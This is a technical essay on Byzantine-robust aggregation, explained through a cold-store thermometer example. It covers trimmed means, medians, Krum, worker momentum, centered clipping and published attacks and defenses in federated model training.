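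| Adds 10 °C to its thermometer's reading | 1.50 °C | 0.15 °C | 0.11 °C |

The robust rules do much better than the mean against the 10 °C lie, but they barely help against the small bias that the validators use. That bias moves the trimmed mean by 0.058 °C and the median by 0.057 °C, compared with 0.060 °C for the mean.

The robust rules do worse than the mean if the validators report a fixed amount above the true temperature, which they can estimate well from the other readings on their shared screen. Trimming then removes few of the false readings, and each one that remains makes up a fourteenth of the result, compared with a twentieth in the mean. For the same reason, a bank in the middle eight of the LIBOR panel had twice the influence it would have had under a plain mean.

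The median depends only on how many readings fall on each side of it. A validator who always reports 0.4 °C above the true temperature is nearly always on the high side, so this lie moves the median almost as far as a 10 °C lie would. Adding 0.4 °C to a real reading has less effect, because the thermometer's noise often leaves the result below the true temperature.

As with LIBOR, a large lie can still shift the result after the rule has excluded it. When three readings are 10 °C too high, the trimmed mean drops them along with the three lowest honest readings. The remaining fourteen are the highest of the seventeen honest readings, so their average is about 0.15 °C too high.

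A robust rule limits the harm from a lie of any size, but it can't remove a lie that looks like an honest reading. If it rejected every reading more than 0.3 °C from the middle, it would also reject over half of the honest ones. The mean is better than the median against validators who overstate the true temperature by a fixed amount of up to about 0.7 °C, and better than the trimmed mean up to just under 1 °C. An operator who was sure that nobody would lie by more than about 0.7 °C would have little reason to give up the mean.

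Robust rules are also somewhat less accurate than the mean when everyone is honest. The typical random error in one round is 0.11 °C for the mean, 0.12 °C for the trimmed mean and 0.14 °C for the median. This extra error is small and worth accepting for protection against a 10 °C lie.

Guessing f too low can cause a much larger error. Suppose four validators add 10 °C and the trimmed mean drops only three readings from each end. One false reading remains, and the result is about 0.8 °C too high. The median would be only 0.16 °C too high, because it doesn't depend on f and works as long as most sources are honest.

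### A guarantee for the worst case

The figures above depend on the normal distribution and on three particular kinds of lie. A guarantee has to hold for any honest readings and any lie. The usual form is the (f, kappa)-robustness condition, which Allouah and colleagues introduced. An aggregation rule meets it if, for every possible set of n inputs and every choice of n − f of them as the honest ones,

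(output of the rule − honest mean)² ≤ kappa × (honest spread)²

Kappa is the robustness coefficient, and a smaller one is better. If kappa is 4, the error is at most twice the honest spread. For lists of numbers, the condition uses the distance between lists instead of the difference between two numbers. The mean has no finite kappa, because one lie can move it any distance while the honest spread stays the same.

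The condition compares the output with the average of the honest readings, so it doesn't protect against an error those readings all share, such as one from a badly calibrated batch.

Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a kappa below f/(n − 2f), or meet the condition at all if half or more of the sources are Byzantine. To see why, suppose seventeen thermometers read 2 °C and three read 3 °C. The three high readings may be the false ones, in which case the honest readings all agree, their spread is zero, and the rule has to return exactly 2 °C.

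But the three dishonest validators may instead be among those who reported 2 °C. In that case, fourteen honest validators reported 2 °C and three correctly reported 3 °C, perhaps because their thermometers hang beside the loading door. The honest mean is 2.176 °C and the honest spread is 0.381 °C. The rule receives the same twenty numbers as before, so it must again return 2 °C, which is now wrong by 0.176 °C, or 0.46 of the honest spread. A cleverer formula can't help, because the numbers don't show which case is true.

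For n = 20 and f = 3, the lower limit on kappa is 3/14, or 0.214. Its square root is 0.46, so with an honest spread of 0.5 °C no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.23 °C. This is nearly four times the 0.06 °C by which the three validators move the mean, because a guarantee must also hold for much worse lies than theirs and for honest readings that differ in whatever way makes the error largest.

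A rule with a finite kappa can still be a poor one. Allouah and colleagues derived a coefficient for each of the main rules, and in the cold store these guarantee an error of at most 0.62 °C for the trimmed mean, 1.21 °C for the median and 1.35 °C for Krum. Such limits can be higher than necessary, so Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's optimal coefficient as the smallest kappa for which the condition holds. They narrowed the range in which Krum's optimal coefficient can lie and gave the first guarantee for MultiKrum, which practitioners had long preferred even though it had none.

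The paper leaves the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the median as an open problem, but a short calculation gives both for a single temperature. Raising a reading can never lower either result, so the three validators do the most harm by reporting extremely high temperatures. The trimmed mean then drops their readings along with the three lowest honest ones. Its error is largest, relative to the spread, when those three honest thermometers agree with each other and the other fourteen also agree. If the gap between the two groups is D, the error is 3D/17 and the squared spread is 42D²/289. The squared error divided by the squared spread is 9/42, or 3/14. This equals the lower limit, so no rule can give a better guarantee for a single temperature.

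For the median, the worst case has nine honest thermometers at one temperature and eight at a higher one. The error is 9D/17, the squared spread is 72D²/289, and kappa is 81/72, or 1.125. With a spread of 0.5 °C, the worst errors for the cold store are as follows:

| Rule | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.23 °C |
| Median | 0.53 °C |
| MultiKrum, averaging 17 readings | Between 0.46 and 0.92 °C |
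| Krum | Between 0.53 and 1.33 °C |
| Mean | No limit |

These worst cases could occur in a real store. Suppose fourteen honest thermometers read 2.0 °C and three beside the cooling unit correctly read 0.69 °C. The honest mean is 1.77 °C. If the validators report extremely high temperatures, the trimmed mean discards the three cold readings and returns 2.0 °C. The median is most vulnerable in a store with two rooms, such as one with nine honest thermometers at 1.5 °C and eight at 2.5 °C. Three falsely high readings are enough to move the median from the colder room's temperature to the warmer one's.

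### What the shape of the honest readings changes

Statisticians studied the same problem long before anyone trained models on many computers. In 1964 Peter Huber described a contamination model in which each observation comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from any other distribution with probability ε. For the cold store, ε is 0.15, the share of its validators that are dishonest. In this model, the best achievable error depends on what the operator knows about the honest distribution.

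If the honest readings are normally distributed, the error can shrink roughly in proportion to ε, the share of false readings, when ε is small. A comparison of two stores shows why it can't shrink faster. Suppose one store is at 2.00 °C and another is at 2.22 °C. Attackers who control 15 percent of the readings in each store can choose false values that give both stores the same distribution of readings. Any rule must then give the same answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.11 °C in one of them. Huber proved that with plenty of data the median achieves this limit, so no other rule has a smaller worst-case bias.

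If the operator knows only that the honest readings have a limited variance (the square of their spread), the best guarantee is of order √ε. This is the robustness limit in another form, since f/(n − 2f) equals ε/(1 − 2ε). For an honest spread of 0.5 °C, the smallest errors that a rule could guarantee are:

| Share of false readings | Normal honest readings | Only the variance is limited |
|---|---|---|
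| 15% | 0.11 °C | 0.23 °C |
| 5% | 0.03 °C | 0.12 °C |
| 1% | 0.006 °C | 0.05 °C |

The first column of errors leaves out random error, which would add to them in a single round of twenty readings.

The two columns differ because a limited variance allows a few honest sources to be very far from the rest. One honest reading in a hundred could be ten spreads away from the others and move the true average by about a tenth of a spread. Ignoring this reading causes an error of that size, but counting it means a false reading in the same place can also distort the result. If honest readings are normally distributed, a value that far out practically never occurs, so the rule can safely ignore it.

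Removing dishonest sources therefore helps the operator less when honest ones differ for good reasons. Reducing the share of false readings from 15 to 1 percent cuts the unavoidable error to about an eighteenth of its size if the readings are normally distributed, but only to about a fifth otherwise. The operator should check the shape of the honest readings' distribution, as well as its spread, before relying on the smaller error figures. For example, readings from thermometers near a door, in a cold corner and in the middle of a store are unlikely to follow a single normal distribution.

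### Which rule to use

Experiments confirm that lasting differences between honest sources cause much of the trouble. Allouah and colleagues had seventeen computers train a model to recognize handwritten digits. Four of them were Byzantine, and the honest ones held very different mixtures of digits. The researchers tried five attacks on each rule. The model's accuracy was 98 percent without an attack, and random guessing would give about 10 percent.

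They also tested a preparatory step called nearest neighbor mixing. Before the rule combines the inputs, this step replaces each one with the average of its n − f nearest inputs, counting itself. The honest inputs become more alike, which leaves less room for a false one. The lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks was:

| Rule | Alone | After nearest neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
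| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Mixing made a large difference, although even the best combination lost 19 percentage points. The benefit may not carry over to the cold store, because the experiment ran for 800 rounds, so small errors could accumulate, and its inputs were long lists. The proven guarantee for mixing multiplies kappa + 1 by 8f/(n − f). With 3 Byzantine sources among 20, this factor is 1.41, so the guarantee is weaker than the one the median already has for a single temperature. With 10 Byzantine sources among 1,000, the factor is 0.08, and the guarantee is much stronger.

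A rule's best result can be misleading. González and colleagues tested a trimmed mean combined with mixing and a limit on the size of each input. With ten honest sources and two Byzantine ones, it did well against one attack and badly against two others. They therefore judge each rule by its result under the attack that hurts it most. An operator can similarly test rules by replaying old records with false readings of several kinds and sizes, then comparing each rule's worst outcome. The false readings include small shifts, because large outliers alone would make every robust rule look good.

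No rule has performed best in every setting. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested leading defenses without telling the server which attack to expect, and found that each had a weakness. They suggest choosing among several rules as conditions change. They also note that many published attacks assume detailed knowledge of the honest inputs, which is a reason to doubt the most alarming results. That assumption is realistic in the cold store, because the validators can see all the readings. Hiding the screen until everyone has reported would make it harder to tailor a false reading to the others, and would take almost no effort.

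*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets the system learn how much weight to give each source while it trains the model. This method did better than standard rules, especially when honest data differed widely and many sources were malicious. It needs two exchanges with every source per round, and each source must report how well the model fits its own data. Thermometers have nothing comparable to report, so the method is of little use for combining temperatures.

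For the cold store, the trimmed mean is probably the best choice if the operator is confident that no more than three validators are dishonest. It has the strongest worst-case guarantee for a single temperature and loses little accuracy when everyone is honest. If more than three could be dishonest, the median is safer, as long as the thermometers don't fall into two groups like those in the two-room store. Krum and Bulyan are more relevant to model training, where each source sends a long list. Newer evidence suggests that MultiKrum is better than Krum. Bareilles and colleagues found that its guarantee is never worse than Krum's and is often better, and they cite several experiments where it also performed better.

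The choice of rule will hardly reduce the 0.06 °C bias, so the operator also needs to change the inputs. One way is to reduce the spread among honest readings through calibration. If this cut the spread from 0.5 to 0.25 °C, the unavoidable worst-case error would fall from 0.23 to 0.12 °C, and a reading that was 0.4 °C too high would stand out more. The corrections have to come from a trusted instrument, because corrections calculated from the validators' past reports would already contain the bias.

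A trusted instrument can also get around the limit on kappa, which applies only when the center has just the sources' own inputs. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that methods that score sources against clean data fall outside the usual framework, though they add that such data is often unavailable. It is easier to get in a cold store than in most model training. The operator could compare the other twenty thermometers with one that is sealed, regularly calibrated and impossible for any validator to alter. Over many rounds, even a difference of 0.06 °C would become visible.

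## Limiting small biases that are repeated round after round

Rules such as the median and trimmed mean use no information from earlier rounds. They are enough if the system uses each result once and then discards it, but not if each round builds on the one before, as in the weekly recalibration that left the cold store 3.1 °C off after a year.

When errors carry over from one round to the next, a constant bias accumulates faster than random noise. The total bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while noise partly cancels, so its total grows with the square root of that number. In each round, the mean of the twenty thermometers has a typical random error of 0.11 °C and a bias of 0.06 °C. If every error carried over in full, 100 rounds would produce about 1.1 °C of random error and 6 °C of bias.

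Someone would notice frozen produce long before that, but a slow drift is harder to notice when many computers train a model together, because training takes thousands of rounds and nobody knows beforehand what the model's adjustable numbers should be. In each round, every computer, or worker, looks at a few examples and calculates a gradient, a list of how the model's error on those examples would change with each adjustable number. A central server combines the workers' results and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The workers see different examples, so honest gradients differ by chance.

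### A push hidden inside the honest spread

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) worked out how far a group of corrupt workers could shift its values and still pass for honest. Designers of robust rules had mostly assumed that an attacker must send values far from the honest ones. Suppose the honest values of one adjustable number follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the corrupt workers all send μ + zσ. If enough honest values are even further from the mean in the same direction, the false value becomes the median, and any rule that favors values near the middle will keep it.

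In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupt. A majority takes 26, so two honest workers' values must fall beyond the false one. Baruch and colleagues treated this as two workers in 50, or 4 percent, which gives a z of 1.75. But only 26 workers are honest, so the share should be two in 26, which gives a z of about 1.4. A reviewer gave this corrected formula in the NeurIPS reviews published with *A Little Is Enough* (2019), and later papers use it too.

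A smaller group can add much less bias before its readings usually stop being the median. If three of the cold store's twenty validators are biased, eight honest readings would have to lie beyond the false one, and the corrected formula gives a limit of only 0.07 standard deviations, or about 0.04 °C.

The best-known result of the paper is that 20 percent of the workers could cut a model's accuracy by 50 percent. The model sorted small photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR-10, into ten categories. The corrupt fifth of the workers shifted every adjustable number by one standard deviation. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6 percent, and the paper reports these drops:

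| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | About 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | About 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | About 29% |
| Krum | 66% | About 20% |

The last column assumes that the drops are shares of the original accuracy, because a model can't lose 66 percentage points from 59.6 percent. Another of the paper's tests supports this reading. When all the workers shifted their values by one standard deviation, accuracy fell to 20.9 percent. Krum copies a single worker's values, so if it keeps selecting a corrupt worker, accuracy should fall to about the same level.

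The plain mean did best because it diluted the false values with all the honest ones. It likewise beats the median in the cold store when the false values are only slightly off, but a single hugely false value would still make the mean badly wrong.

This was an early demonstration on small models, and one NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments oversimplified. The abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) gives the share of corrupt workers as "less than 25%" and reports the same halving on two more image collections. The attack also works only if honest workers disagree enough to hide it, as the conference's abstract of the paper states.

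The attack does damage by pushing in the same direction round after round. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* by running the attack against a trimmed mean, then rerunning it with the push reversed every other round. The false values were just as far from the honest mean, but the model trained normally.

### Why a rule without memory keeps an error

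Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness is not specific to a few badly designed rules. Their theorem covers every method that would give the same result if the workers swapped names within each round. The mean, median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and Bulyan all belong to this group. For any such method there is a training problem on which the model's expected error stays above the lowest possible error by at least a constant times

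δσ²/μ

Here δ is the share of dishonest workers, and σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. μ now stands for how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from their best values. The number of rounds does not appear in the formula, so longer training doesn't help.

A ball in a bowl illustrates the formula. The bottom of the bowl is the best model, and μ is how steeply the sides curve. A constant sideways push of size b moves the ball until the slope balances the push, at a distance of b/μ from the bottom and a height of b²/(2μ). Even a weak push therefore moves the ball far if the bowl is shallow. Dishonest workers can hide a push of roughly σ√δ in the noise, which gives a height of the order of δσ²/μ.

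Like the proof of the lower limit on kappa, this proof compares two situations that a rule can't tell apart. In the first, everyone is honest, but workers occasionally send unusual gradients that carry real information and change the best answer. In the second, the unusual gradients are all false, and the best answer is different. A fixed group of dishonest workers sends them in the same numbers as chance would have produced. With a probability of at least one half, the server receives the same set of gradients in every round of both situations. A method that ignores which worker sent each gradient is therefore wrong in at least one of them.

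The workers' names would help to tell the two situations apart, because the rare gradients come from different workers each time in the first and repeatedly from the same group in the second.

The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) dishonest workers, where t is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds the minimum is 32, so the theorem does not formally apply to three validators. The same ambiguity still arises in the cold store. If three of twenty readings are 1 °C high in every round, it matters whether they come from the same three validators.

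Keeping records across rounds helps only if the dishonest sources stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set of workers could be dishonest in each round, the limit would apply to every method, including those that keep records. They suggest registering all participants in advance. In the cold store, each validator would need a personal login, because someone who could open a new account every month would never build up a record. Validators would also have to keep the same record when they moved to another thermometer.

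### Averaging each source over time

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose starts with a running average for each source. In every round the average becomes

β × old average + (1 − β) × newest value

In model training, worker momentum means that each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of its latest one. If β, the weight on the previous average, is 0.9, the running average covers roughly the last ten rounds, and at 0.99 it covers roughly the last hundred. Averaging reduces the random noise in honest workers' gradients but doesn't reduce a bias that is the same every round.

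The effect on the cold store is large. Suppose the temperature is steady, honest readings differ only through noise, and three validators add 0.4 °C. The system applies the trimmed mean to the running averages:

| β | Honest spread | Size of the 0.4 °C bias | Error of the trimmed mean | Largest error any lie could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 0.5 °C | 0.8 spreads | 0.06 °C | 0.23 °C |
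| 0.9 | 0.11 °C | 3.5 spreads | 0.03 °C | 0.05 °C |
| 0.99 | 0.04 °C | 11 spreads | 0.01 °C | 0.02 °C |

After about a hundred rounds the biased averages are far outside the honest range, so the trimmed mean drops them. It also drops the three lowest honest averages, which causes the small remaining error.

A temperature averaged over a hundred rounds would be slow to reflect a real change, such as a door being left open. The operator can avoid this delay by taking the temperature from the latest readings and averaging only each validator's difference from the group's result. The operator can then use that average to correct or exclude the validator.

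Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a new aggregation rule, centered clipping. Centered clipping starts from a reference point, normally the previous round's result, and calculates each new value's difference from it. It reduces any difference larger than a set limit to that limit, then adds the average of the differences to the reference point. If the reference is 2 °C and the limit is 0.5 °C, one reading of 12 °C among 20 counts as 2.5 °C and raises the result by 0.025 °C.

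Clipping alone doesn't reduce a bias of 0.4 °C, which is under that limit. But once the system has averaged each source over a hundred rounds, honest values lie so close together that the limit can fall to 0.1 °C. The three validators could then keep the result only about 0.02 °C too high. Using the rule doesn't require knowing how many sources are dishonest, and it takes less computing than Krum. Its proven guarantee is weak, however. The guarantee applies only when at most 10 percent of sources are dishonest, compared with 15 percent in the cold store, and it allows a squared error of up to 4,000 times the dishonest share times the squared distance between honest values.

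The guarantee is better for training with momentum, because the error from noise keeps shrinking as training goes on. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved all the rules. Centered clipping did best, and under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

### How many readings expose a constant bias

Suppose the operator has a trusted reference thermometer and compares one validator's readings with it. The average of N differences has a standard error, or typical random error, of 0.5/√N °C. A bias of b is three standard errors from zero when N is (1.5/b)²:

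| Constant bias | Readings until it equals three standard errors | Readings for a 98% chance of crossing that line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 °C | 15 | 40 |
| 0.2 °C | 57 | 157 |
| 0.1 °C | 225 | 625 |
| 0.05 °C | 900 | 2,500 |

At one reading every five minutes, 15 readings take an hour and a quarter, and 900 take about three days. The last column is needed because noise can also hide a bias. After 15 readings, a validator who adds 0.4 °C has only about an even chance of being over the line, while an honest validator would be over it on the high side about once in 740 checks.

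These counts assume that the errors in successive readings are independent. If the sun warms a thermometer's casing all morning, a hundred readings from that morning contain much less information than a hundred spread over a month. A running total called a CUSUM can do the same job without waiting for a fixed number of readings.

Without a trusted reference, the operator can compare each validator with the mean of all twenty. The three dishonest validators have raised that mean by 0.06 °C, so each appears to add 0.34 °C, and the operator needs about 20 readings to expose one.

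Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, where five simulated cameras, one of them malicious, trained a shared fire-detection model. Their system kept running totals of each camera's contributions over 10 and 30 rounds, and permanently removed any camera whose total drifted too far from the others. It took about 6 rounds to remove a camera that pushed weakly in the wrong direction, about 17 to remove one that shrank its contributions by half, and 28 to remove one that shrank them by 30 percent. The system never caught a camera that shrank its contributions by 20 percent or less, but the model's accuracy hardly changed in those cases.

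Krum, which keeps no record of earlier rounds, kept choosing the malicious camera's contribution in about 35 percent of rounds when the camera shrank it by 40 to 50 percent. Even then, the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a persistent bias shows up in records than that the bias would have ruined the model. It also had only one attacker, who never changed tactics.

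Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal a high-risk decision, and an honest thermometer beside the loading door could be the first one removed. Such mistakes are more likely when the record is too short. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) describes a defense for search systems in which each user tests other people's models against the user's own past searches. With too few searches, noise dominates, and the defense may reject honest people's models and accept malicious ones. In that system, a fairly short history was enough.

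### Attackers can use the history too

Centered clipping depends on a reference point that attackers can predict, the previous round's result. Özfatura and colleagues showed in 2022 that corrupt workers can stay close to this reference, where the rule clips little or nothing, and still push steadily in a harmful direction, because clipping depends only on a value's distance from the reference, not its direction. Momentum helped the attackers in one respect, because it made the reference change more slowly, which kept their pushes aligned. With five corrupt workers among 25, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 35 percent in the setup that Karimireddy and colleagues had recommended.

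A later attack is stronger still. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, a paper they revised in March 2026, combined a small push on most of a model's adjustable numbers with a larger one on a few sensitive numbers. They again used CIFAR-10 and five corrupt workers among 25, all with momentum. The model's final accuracy was:

| Attack | Centered clipping, similar data | Centered clipping, differing data | Trimmed mean, similar data | Trimmed mean, differing data |
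|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 81% | 60% | 73% | 42% |
| 2022 attack | 47% | 29% | 63% | 56% |
| Hybrid attack | 34% | 18% | 40% | 10% |

"Differing data" means that the honest workers held different mixtures of pictures. Every attack did more harm under this condition, and the hybrid attack reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean to the level of random guessing. The main tests assumed that attackers could predict the honest workers' contributions, but in a separate test attackers did about as well using only their own data.

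The 2022 paper also proposed a defense. The server sorts the workers into partly random groups and clips their updates one group at a time, with a new reference point each time, so attackers can't easily predict where to hide. This defense kept accuracy near normal against the attacks in that paper, but the main tests of the hybrid attack did not include it.

These attacks rely on models with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, which give an attacker many ways to hide a false value. A validator can only move a temperature up or down, so the results probably exaggerate the danger to a set of thermometers. But a validator who knows about the checks can still adapt to them. If the operator tests each validator's average over 225 readings, a bias just under 0.1 °C will often pass. Three such validators would move the mean by 0.015 °C instead of 0.06 °C, and the weekly recalibration would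 drift by about 0.8 °C in a year instead of 3.1 °C. Longer records would reduce the drift further.

A validator could also add 0.4 °C when a pallet is close to the discard limit and subtract it at other times, so that the long-run average would show no bias. The operator therefore needs a separate average for readings close to the limit.

### The error that averaging leaves

Lasting differences between honest sources are a more basic limit, because they survive averaging just as a dishonest bias does. Ruan and colleagues worked out how much error each kind of difference leaves behind when training uses a rule with a finite robustness coefficient, kappa. Without momentum, the error that never goes away is of the order of

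kappa × (σ² + G²) / (1 − kappa × B²)

With momentum, it is of the order of

kappa × G² / (1 − kappa × B²)

The error here is the squared size of the overall gradient, which is zero when no small change would improve the model. As before, σ² is the variance of the noise. G measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ when the overall gradient is zero, and B measures how much more they differ when it is large. Momentum removes σ² from the formula, but G² remains no matter how long training lasts. If kappa × B² reaches 1, the guarantee no longer holds.

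The same split applies to the cold store. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 °C for the noise in honest readings and 0.3 °C for the lasting differences caused by the thermometers' positions. With the trimmed mean's kappa of 3/14, the largest possible error in one round is about 0.27 °C. Averaging each thermometer's readings, even over a very long time, can't reduce this below about 0.14 °C.

Ruan and colleagues also proved that these formulas can't be improved by more than a constant factor when only a rule's kappa is known. Their proof uses a specially built rule that errs as badly as its kappa allows, so a real trimmed mean may do better on a particular problem. But an earlier theorem, which they cite, limits how far any deterministic method can reduce the error from lasting differences. That limit has the same form as theirs when kappa is as small as possible.

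Their experiments tested the two causes separately. With 17 honest workers, momentum brought robust rules close to ordinary training when the workers' data were similar but their gradients were noisy. When the data differed widely and the gradients had little noise, momentum made almost no difference, and the rules stayed noticeably worse than ordinary training. When four of the 17 workers were Byzantine, momentum helped against all three attacks tested, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*, but a gap remained.

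In the cold store, a long record can show that one thermometer's values are always 0.4 °C above the others, but not whether the validator or the thermometer's position is responsible. To find out, the operator can move validators between thermometers. If the extra 0.4 °C moves with the validator, that person or program is the likely cause. If it stays, the cause is probably the thermometer or its position.

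## Checking whether the guarantees apply to the operation

Every guarantee for the trimmed mean, the median or a running average depends on conditions that a real store may not meet. The theorems state them in symbols, but an operator can turn them into five questions:

| Question | What breaks if the answer is no | How the operator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a known limit on the number of dishonest sources? | False readings survive trimming, and no rule works once half the sources are dishonest | The result jumps when the rule drops one more reading from each end |
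| Does each source keep the same identity? | Long records no longer expose a steady bias | Many accounts are new and have short histories |
| Are honest errors independent? | Averaging removes much less noise than the formulas promise | The mean scatters too widely around a trusted thermometer |
| Do honest sources measure the same thing? | The rule may drop correct readings and keep false ones | Some thermometers differ from the rest for months, whoever checks them |
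| Can the operator trust the program that combines the inputs? | No guarantee applies | A separate calculation from the original inputs gives a different result |

The operator has to set the trimmed mean's limit f in advance, and can test a guess by trimming more readings. For example, if four validators each add 10 °C, dropping four readings from each end instead of three cuts the error from about 0.8 °C to about 0.2 °C. Honest readings would hardly ever make the result shift that much. But the test won't reveal a fourth validator who adds only 0.4 °C. To set the limit for small biases, the operator has to know about the people involved, such as who shares a shift or an employer.

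Fixed identities are easy to arrange for twenty validators but very hard for the users of a website. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. They argue that learning systems should train only on data with a cryptographic signature proving that it came from a known source. A signature stops one validator from posing as several, but it doesn't stop a validator from lying under their own name.

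Independence is easy to overlook because it can fail even when everyone is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues include it in their definition of a robust rule. Suppose a fifth of the variance in every thermometer's error comes from one shared cause that changes daily, such as humidity. The mean of twenty readings then has a typical error of about 0.24 °C instead of 0.11 °C, roughly the same as the mean of four independent readings. Even a thousand thermometers would only reduce the error to 0.22 °C.

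The theorems also assume an honest center. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studies apps that train a shared model on their users' phones. It notes that an insider with enough access to corrupt a tenth or more of the phones could probably also control the central server, making the choice of aggregation rule irrelevant. In the cold store, a technician who can edit the program, or the corrections it applies to each thermometer, has the same power. The operator can guard against this by keeping signed copies of the original readings and having someone else recalculate a sample of the results.

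### A warm corner and a biased validator

The hardest question to answer is whether the contributors are all measuring the same thing. Three thermometers in a warm corner can correctly read 0.4 °C above the others. The readings can be exactly the same if the store is evenly cool and the validators for those three thermometers add 0.4 °C. The extra 0.06 °C in the mean is real in the first case and an error in the second.

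The lower limit on kappa comes from the same ambiguity. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the proof that needs only the range of the honest values. If honest readings can differ by up to 1 °C, three dishonest sources among twenty can cause an error of at least 0.09 °C. If honest readings can differ by up to 3 °C, they can cause an error of at least 0.26 °C, because a larger lie can pass for a legitimate difference.

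In their 2022 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues warn against treating every unusual input as false, just to be safe, in systems that learn from people's opinions. People honestly disagree about which posts count as hate speech, for example, so a system that ignores outliers may be ignoring a minority. In a cold store, if the rule drops the warm corner's readings, the system will report a satisfactory temperature while the produce in that corner spoils.

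The operator may not need a single average. It could divide the store into four zones of five thermometers and take a separate median for each. Honest readings within a zone would be more alike, and the warm corner's temperature would be reported separately. But three dishonest validators in one zone would be a majority there. If the operator assigns validators to thermometers at random, the chance that all three land in the same zone is about 3.5 percent. Reassigning them regularly would keep a dishonest majority from lasting.

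### Failures with no attacker

Median-like rules can fail even when every source is honest. In Karimireddy and colleagues' simplest example, an odd number of sources each report either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many sources there are.

Another of their examples is a skewed distribution. No value is below 1, most are slightly above it, and a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5 and the median is 1.26, and collecting more data does not close the gap. Honest readings could have this shape if most thermometers were close to the target temperature and a few near the door were much warmer. With a spread of 0.5 °C, the median would be about 0.14 °C too low, more than twice the error that the three dishonest validators cause in the mean. A trimmed mean that drops 15 percent from each end would be about 0.1 °C too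 low.

The same thing happened in an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers made each digit half as common as the one before, so the two most common digits made up about 75 percent of the pictures. Sixteen honest workers trained a model, each using one picture at a time. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits, so its accuracy got no higher than about 75 percent. The trimmed mean and centered clipping did not have this problem.

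Pears make up 5 percent of the cold store's produce. If the store trained its classifier with a median-like rule, the classifier might never become accurate on pears, and its overall accuracy could still be about 95 percent. The operator should therefore check accuracy separately for each kind of produce.

### How differences hide dishonest labelers

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, worked out whether a few wholly corrupt workers do more harm than the same amount of bad data spread thinly over everyone. Suppose f of n workers have entirely false data, and in addition b of the m examples that each worker holds may be false. For a broad class of training problems, the smallest error that a method can guarantee is of the order of

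(f/n) × ζ²/μ + (b/m) × σ²/μ

Here ζ² measures how much the average gradient differs between honest workers, and σ² measures how much gradients vary between examples in one worker's data. As before, μ describes how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one.

Five percent of the cold store's labels could be wrong because two of the forty labelers get everything wrong, or because all forty each get 25 of their 500 items wrong. If the labelers see very different produce, ζ² is large and the two bad labelers do more harm, because their labels look odd but so do those of many honest labelers. If every labeler gets a random mixture, ζ² is small, and the errors spread across all forty may do more harm.

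The formula applies to training that keeps each labeler's contribution separate, which the store could do because it knows who labeled what. Assigning items at random would then make it much harder for a wholly dishonest labeler to hide. It would also stop the same two people from labeling all the pears.

Many tests of robust rules have been too lenient in this respect. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), a workshop paper, adapted known attacks to exploit differences between honest workers' data. It found that these differences gave attackers more opportunity, and warns that existing defenses may create a false sense of security.

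### When attackers can change only labels

The theorems about Byzantine sources allow for lies of any size, but many contributors can tell only lies of bounded size. A labeler who calls a fresh pear spoiled is still labeling a real photograph, and one wrong label has a limited effect on the model.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, showed that the plain mean can be the better choice against such attackers. They assume that every worker follows the training procedure exactly, but that any number of the labels held by the poisoned workers may be wrong. Their result depends on three quantities:

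- δ is the share of workers that are poisoned.
- A is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's average gradient and the average for all the honest workers.
- ξ is the largest distance between one honest worker's average gradient and the average for all the honest workers.

After long training, the mean leaves an error of the order of δ²A². The researchers also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ², unless it knows which workers are poisoned. If honest workers differ from one another about as much as poisoned workers differ from them, A and ξ are similar, so the mean is as good as any method without that knowledge, apart from a constant factor.

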